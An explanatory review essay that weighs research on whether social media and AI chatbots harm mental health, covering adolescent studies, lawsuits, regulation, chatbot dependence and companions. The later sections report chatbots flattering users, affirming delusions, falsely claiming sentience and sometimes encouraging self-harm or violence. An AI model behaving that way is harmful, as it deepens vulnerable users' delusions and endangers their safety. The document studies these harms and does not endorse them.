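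Some of the best evidence that social media harms mental health comes from a time before ranked feeds. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 as a natural experiment, and found that students' mental health worsened after it reached their campus. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so the harm came from something other than a recommender system, perhaps comparison with classmates. Instagram's main feed was also chronological until 2016, several years after teenage depression began to rise in the United States. Recommender systems may have made matters worse since, especially on TikTok, which depends on them far more than Facebook did, but hardly any experiments have tested that directly.

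### The dispute over adolescents

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch make the most comprehensive case for harm to adolescents in the *World Happiness Report 2026*. They separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents today from the harder question of whether it caused the rise in teenage mental illness in the 2010s. On the first, Haidt and Rausch present seven lines of evidence:

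1. **Young people.** A quarter of American teenage girls say that social media harms their mental health, and half say that it harms their sleep.
2. **Parents, teachers and clinicians.** In a survey of more than 1,000 clinicians by Meta itself, 85% agreed that social media can be addictive.
3. **Company documents.** A senior data scientist at Meta wrote that some users were addicted, and a TikTok executive said that the product had compulsive use "baked into it".
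4. **Cross-sectional studies**, which survey people once. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.
5. **Longitudinal studies**, which follow people over time. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression.
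6. **Experiments.** Across 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants, cutting down reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28.
7. **Natural experiments.** Mental health worsened after high-speed internet reached parts of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, most of all among young people.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary heavy use of these platforms makes adolescents depressed and anxious. They agree that many adolescents encounter bullying, sexual harassment or extortion there, all of which can happen to a teenager who isn't addicted.

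The first three lines mostly record what people believe. Users and their parents can notice lost sleep, but it is hard for them to tell whether social media caused a depression, particularly after years of news reports that it does. The surveys also found benefits. For instance, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that a product can be unsafe even if most users benefit from it. That is true, but the benefits still matter when deciding whether to ban it.

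*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had a similar association with wellbeing. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch respond that such averages combine different technologies, sexes and outcomes. In Hancock's data, social media use had a correlation of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

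Even a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression, but a correlation that small can reflect a doubled risk. Suppose that a fifth of teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of everyone else. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then just 0.12. The two sides are partly describing the same data with different statistics. Haidt and Rausch have the stronger argument on this point, although a doubled risk doesn't prove causation any more than a small correlation does.

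The psychologist Candice Odgers argued for reverse causation in *Nature* in 2024, saying that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. In Canada, Heffer, Good and colleagues (2019) found that depressive symptoms predicted girls' later social media use, but social media use did not predict later symptoms (*The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*). Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited don't support her claim, and that in a large American cohort, increases in social media use came before increases in depression.

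However, they go too far in calling the longitudinal evidence "clear and consistent". Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no sign that heavier social media use led to more internalizing symptoms a year later (*How Do Social Media Use, Gaming Frequency, and Internalizing Symptoms Predict Each Other*).

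The experimental evidence is weak. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting down improves mental health. Haidt and Rausch point to a reanalysis in which breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156. They compare the effect of short breaks to withdrawal. This is plausible, but other researchers divided the experiments by length after the results were known, and the two large deactivation experiments lasted six weeks and found benefits smaller than 0.156.

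Participants in these experiments also know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better without it. In 2020, Meta ran a trial with Nielsen, a media measurement company, and found that a week without Facebook reduced depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dismissed the result as "tainted" by media coverage. It had a motive to dismiss it, but the objection applies to every trial that relies on participants' own reports of how they feel.

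Haidt and Rausch's estimate of what would happen if everyone cut down depends heavily on the size of the effect. They use a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below that line. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average effect on wellbeing in the trials they rely on, reduces this to 5.0%, a fall of about a third. Raising it by 0.060 standard deviations, the effect in the large Facebook experiment, reduces it only to 6.8%, a fall of about a ninth. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally, and both use an effect that researchers measured mostly in adults.

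The biggest gap in the evidence is the shortage of trials on younger teenagers. One of the experiments that Haidt and Rausch emphasise recruited 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, who benefited from cutting down to an hour of social media a day for three weeks. Haidt and Rausch argue that brief trials on young adults underestimate the harm, because puberty is a sensitive period and because one person who quits can't move their friends' social life back offline. They may be right, but their argument shows only that the trials could have missed a larger effect, not that they did.

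The natural experiments do include adolescents and changes to whole communities, but broadband also brings games, pornography and streaming, so researchers can't attribute the damage to social media alone. *Estimating the Association Between Facebook Adoption and Well-Being in 72 Countries* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2023) compared the spread of Facebook with wellbeing at the national level and found no evidence of widespread harm, though national averages could easily hide harm to teenage girls.

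The evidence suggests that heavy social media use more likely than not worsens some adolescents' mental health, with girls at greater risk. There is much weaker evidence that social media caused most of the rise in teenage mental illness, and weaker evidence still that recommender systems did.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Haidt and Rausch ask their readers to apply the standard of "more likely than not", which is also used in American civil trials. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied it to one user's claims. The user, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health.

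The jury had to decide whether Meta and YouTube had been negligent, and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. Under California law, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause. The law also requires nine of the twelve jurors to agree. After a five-week trial, the jury found against both companies. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

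The verdict is a judgement about what happened to Kaley. The jury didn't have to decide whether social media addiction is a medical disorder, how many other users had suffered as she had, or what share of her troubles she would have had anyway. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", but the jury could accept that and still find that Meta's apps had contributed.

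American law also affected which harms the jury considered. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Very few experiments have tested how those features affect mental health. The jurors had to decide from other evidence whether the design had harmed her, and their verdict can't substitute for more experiments.

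In early June, the trial judge refused to order a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. The companies were to present their detailed arguments in later filings, and appeals can take a long time.

The companies have so far avoided a second verdict in Los Angeles. Two more teenagers' claims reached jury selection in late October, but Meta settled with both (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap did the same days later, which ended the trial (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every American state and territory.

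### Rules on addictive design

In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act by not properly assessing or reducing the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system.

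TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The company could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. In July, the Commission reached a similar provisional finding against Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", but Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable.

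In November, the Commission made a third provisional finding, which concerns ranking more directly. It objects that when users show interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image, TikTok's main feed recommends more of them (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That could harm a vulnerable user who spends very little time on the app, so a time limit would not necessarily help.

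### Australia's age limit

Australia restricted accounts instead of design. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, found that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% in December to 42.1% in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5% (Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026)). Most children aged 10 to 15 used it just as often as before, and their parents knew less about what they were doing (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026)). Chatbot use did not change significantly, so there was no sign that children had moved to chatbots instead (Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so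 far* (2026)).

A smaller study from the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or other people's. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, but it rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). If use would have risen similarly in the younger groups without the ban, the ban reduced their use by more than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

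These early results measure whether children stopped using social media, not whether those who stopped became happier. So few stopped that even a large benefit to them would barely change the national average.

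## Do people become dependent on chatbots?

Dependence here means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce and that impairs their life. Someone who uses a chatbot for six hours a day at work isn't dependent if they get the work done and can go on holiday without the chatbot. Chatbots have no feed to scroll, so people who overuse them must do so for other reasons, such as their usefulness or the company they seem to offer.

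Most chatbot use is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A small share of messages can still come from many people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. About 4% did so every day.

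### What the questionnaires measure

Estimates of how many people are dependent come from questionnaires, and researchers don't agree on what they should measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of "problematic AI use". Some were about compulsive use, some about emotional attachment, and others about people handing over their thinking to a chatbot. Many defined one of these but measured another.

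One study that Dagnino and colleagues examined combined the following statements into a single score:

- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"

Agreeing with the first statement suggests a loss of control, and agreeing with the second suggests attachment. Agreeing with the third may only mean that ChatGPT is good at finding information. Two people can therefore get the same score even if one has a problem and the other just prefers to use ChatGPT.

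Many of the scales are adapted from older ones for social media, smartphones or computers, and one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. Borrowed items can give misleading results because chatbots are useful. It is a bad sign if a gambler gambles more and more, thinks about it while doing other things and gets restless when unable to do it. A programmer who has recently started writing most of her code with a chatbot might truthfully report all three about her chatbot use, and she would probably be just as restless if her internet connection failed. Dagnino and colleagues object that researchers who use such scales assume heavy AI use works like gambling or gaming, when they ought to test whether it does.

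Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, list habitually delegating writing, problem-solving or decisions as one of four features of AI addiction. Their definition also requires marked impairment, but a risk score that includes delegation will tend to rise with any heavy use.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that "ChatGPT addiction" isn't a valid construct. They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and research on chatbots has not provided it. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

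In *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, Montag and Becker (2026) also call for strict criteria but consider the question open. They suggest testing whether the criteria for gaming disorder fit chatbots. A clinician would then look for someone who, for example, no longer trusts their own judgement, can't work without AI and perhaps loses their job as a result. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises such a disorder, but there are individual cases of impairment. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced them with two sisterly characters and improved over the next ten days.

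Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are right to criticize the scales, which can't support claims such as a Zimbabwean survey's that 32.7% of students show addictive patterns. The prevalence of dependence is therefore unknown, and the flaws in the scales are not evidence that it is rare.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and the topic of conversation (the participant's choice, a set personal topic or a set impersonal topic). They measured loneliness, socialising with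 real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

Across the groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Since every group used a chatbot, either change could have come from something else, such as the time of year. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that voice users were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. People who discussed assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

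People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This link is not evidence that the extra time harmed them, because the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for events during the study, such as a break-up, that could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

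Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. Users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users 4.4, so six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but a text user who spends that long is keener than most. Comparing people with equal usage therefore means comparing different sorts of people, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

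Participants also didn't use the chatbot much. The average participant used it for roughly the required five minutes, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion all evening.

A companion paper from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary users as well. It used automated classifiers to search over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. This analysis covers real behaviour at a scale outsiders cannot match, but it has the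 same weakness as the link in the experiment, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, randomised how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user, which is something companies control. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it, to make five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1. These ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user.

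The 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. Averaged over the month, participants who had them were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, because the most relationship-seeking ones put people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored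 100 existing models, the typical 2025 release fell between the neutral and the moderately relationship-seeking version.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, whose attachment grew while their enjoyment fell. About a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern if both ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, about one more did.

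The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, so none of this amounts to a clinical problem. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They fared about the same as people in a separate study who had only one conversation, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than done harm. But the researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies.

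The trial is good evidence that a company can make people more attached to a chatbot by changing its personality, without making them better off. It is much weaker evidence that attachment becomes dependence, which would require people to find the habit hard to break.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues instead had people stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether participants had used ChatGPT on another device.

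Participants who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, an effect about as large as the gain in wellbeing when people left Facebook for four weeks in 2018. They also saw more people in person, and some reported asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect on loneliness didn't depend on people treating it as a friend.

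The result is uncertain. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for two weeks, though reweighting the data to account for this gave similar estimates. As in the social media experiments, participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower in the group that had given up AI. Yet usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference in how much the two groups were using ChatGPT by then. The break may have changed people's social habits or just how they answered questionnaires.

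The experiment is mildly reassuring about dependence. Of the participants who were asked to stop for two weeks and completed the final survey, 81% complied fully, and on average their emotional state didn't get significantly worse. But the researchers recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, so the experiment left out the people most attached to chatbots, just as the Facebook experiment left out the people most attached to Facebook.

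### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. The companion also relieved it more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a chatbot built for tasks, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the psychology of people's relationships with AI companions. Because the human comparison was with a stranger, the result doesn't show that a companion can replace a friend.

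Over a longer period, even texting with a stranger may reduce loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Montag and Becker cite an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) that found this when comparing a randomly chosen person with a supportive chatbot called Sam. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations.

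Few trials last more than a month, and those that do tend to be small or to test specialised products. In one six-week study, students given a companion designed for wellbeing fared better emotionally than students without it. In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, those who received a care robot became less lonely and less depressed than those who didn't, according to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*. Neither study separates the benefit of the companion from the benefit of novelty and researchers' attention.

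The benefit may also fade. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* cites a study of Hyodol, a talking doll for older people, in which depressive symptoms had fallen at three months but the improvement was gone by six months. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to a warm chatbot improved mood less as the month went on.

For periods close to a year, researchers have had to rely on surveys. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. When the study measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot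 use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displaced human company, but they measured engagement, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have kept using chatbots because they were already isolated and unhappy. Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second.

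The study also lost 63% of its participants, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. Among the established users who did return, 108, or a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within about a year. This suggests that for many people the habit is not very hard to break.

### When a companion changes or disappears

The clearest signs of strong attachment come from people who have lost a chatbot companion. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users on Reddit described grief, anger and distress. Vasiliu compares these reactions to withdrawal. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises the case of a socially isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected and manipulated,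 despite knowing it was software, and stopped using it.

Grief at losing a chatbot is not necessarily a symptom of addiction, since people also grieve for friends and pets. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) distinguish between grief at losing a companion, reliance on it to cope with daily life, and addiction-like use. The Reddit user grieved but was able to leave. Kelly and colleagues also point out that users can lose a companion even if the company doesn't shut it down, because a safety update or a new model may change its personality overnight. They recommend advance notice and a gradual ending, as in psychotherapy, though they have no data on whether this would help.

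Nobody knows how common such distress is. The people who post about it on Reddit are presumably among the most upset, since users who didn't mind the update had little reason to post. The closest thing to a measurement in a general population comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues, where 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. Some of these people were surely just being polite, and few felt worse afterwards.

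Distress at losing an AI companion can be a harm even if the companion was good for the user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares users' lives with how they would have gone if the companion had never existed, and with how they would have gone if its makers had designed it more responsibly. A lonely person might be better off for having had a companion for two years, but worse off than if the company had warned them before shutting it down.

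### Children and teenagers

Lawsuits over the deaths of young users have drawn attention to minors, but there is less good evidence about them than about adults. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Far fewer seem to rely on them for support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

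The main figures on dependence come from Huang and colleagues (2024), who surveyed Chinese adolescents with an average age of about 13. Vasiliu reports that 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% after a semester. The researchers adapted their scale from one for smartphone addiction, so it shares the problems described above, and the sample shrank from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This is some evidence that chatbots were not causing mental health problems in these adolescents, at least over a few months.

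Interviews and similar studies give a more worrying picture of some individuals. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes adolescents and young adults who became attached to chatbots, lost sleep, withdrew from other people, felt distressed without the chatbot and relapsed after trying to cut down. A clinician would look for these problems, but such studies can't show how many young people have them or whether chatbots caused them.

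The large trials recruited adults. Giving 13-year-olds a chatbot designed to make them attached to it would be hard to justify. But with parents' consent, researchers could ask teenagers who already use companion chatbots to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults.

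## Do chatbots cause delusions or suicide?

The most serious harms attributed to chatbots are delusions and suicides that followed long conversations with one. The reported delusions tend to begin when someone raises an odd idea, such as a new theory of physics or a suspicion that the chatbot is conscious, and the chatbot's replies present it as important. The exchange continues for days or weeks, with both adding detail to the idea, until the person is convinced.

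A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Journalists often call the reported cases "AI psychosis", but this is not an established diagnosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models. Using this name also presumes that AI was the cause. People with psychosis have long worked new technology into their delusions. A 1919 paper, for example, describes patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Someone with a delusion about ChatGPT might therefore have had a delusion about another technology, such as television, if chatbots didn't exist.

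### The proposed mechanism

*Technological folie à deux* takes its name from a rare condition in which one person adopts another's delusion. It proposes a feedback loop between the user's psychology and the chatbot's behaviour. Combined with similar proposals, the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who is isolated, short of sleep or mentally unwell tells a chatbot about an unusual idea.
2. The chatbot agrees and adds detail. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and they also make up facts. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that these two flaws together feed delusions in vulnerable users.
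3. The language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its own earlier agreement becomes part of what it builds on.
4. The person spends more time with the chatbot, sleeps less, and sees less of anyone who might disagree.
5. Now more convinced, the person asks more leading questions, and the chatbot agrees again.

Each step is plausible, and experiments have found that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their opinions. But nobody is likely to test the whole loop in an experiment, because it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

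### Case reports

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took magic mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He also talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." In hospital he refused an antipsychotic, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his psychosis.

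*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) reports a case in which drug use played no part. A 30-year-old software developer, unhappy in her marriage, began confiding in a chatbot and eventually used it for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot, so it is impossible to tell which helped. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that the illness may have come first and led her to the chatbot.

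A third patient, a 13-year-old girl, had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers (Aquilina 2026, *Digital Echo Chambers*). She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and her doctors investigated physical causes.

Like incident reports, case reports can't show how common the pattern is, because clinicians have little reason to publish on patients with psychosis who used ChatGPT without apparent harm. Case reports do sometimes record the order of events.

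### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found them through public announcements, word of mouth, journalists and a support group. They used a language model to check every message for 28 features, such as the chatbot claiming to be conscious. On 560 messages that the researchers also labeled themselves, the model agreed with them 78% of the time.

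The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they misrepresented themselves as sentient. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a conscious being. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages.

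Moore and colleagues also manually checked every message in which the language model had detected suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 10%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged the user a third of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 17%, which appears to be how often they discouraged violence.) One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

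These failures are serious whatever caused the delusions, since a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal person to self-harm even if the encouragement has no effect. But the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they have no comparison group and can't tell whether chatbots flatter deluded users more than other users. They also define sycophancy broadly enough to include summarising what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36% of messages, but good therapists do it too. Conversations were longer after romantic messages, which could be because romance kept people talking or because people who were already absorbed became romantic.

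Surveys suggest that harmful replies are much more common, but their figures are hard to believe. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Only about 60% of them used chatbots, so this would be roughly a quarter of users. Some respondents may have been describing role-play or answering carelessly.

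### Psychiatric records and reviews

Medical records avoid some of these problems because patients don't volunteer for them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how psychiatrists searched the notes of 53,974 patients in one Danish region for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. The notes, written from September 2022 to June 2025, mentioned chatbots for 126 patients. For 38 of them, the psychiatrists judged that chatbot use might have contributed to symptoms, most often delusions (11 patients) and suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6). Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

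The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total. The share harmed by chatbots could be higher or lower, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and so will have missed cases, while some of the 38 might have been just as ill without one. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. That seems a sensible basis for a doctor's advice, which requires less proof than a claim that chatbots cause harm.

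Reviews of this evidence can make it sound stronger than it is. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) covered a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm. According to the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper draws on existing research, so it isn't an independent test of whether they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous et al., 2026) found 119 relevant papers, only seven of them about AI psychosis.

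News coverage is even narrower. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* reports that Chung et al. (2026) analyzed 71 news articles about 36 cases of mental health crisis and found that coverage concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI can search far more conversations than any outside researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

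Both figures are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 users are planning suicide, and OpenAI's software detects 4 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. It would flag about 14 users in 10,000, or 0.14%, and about 10 of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions or use euphemisms.

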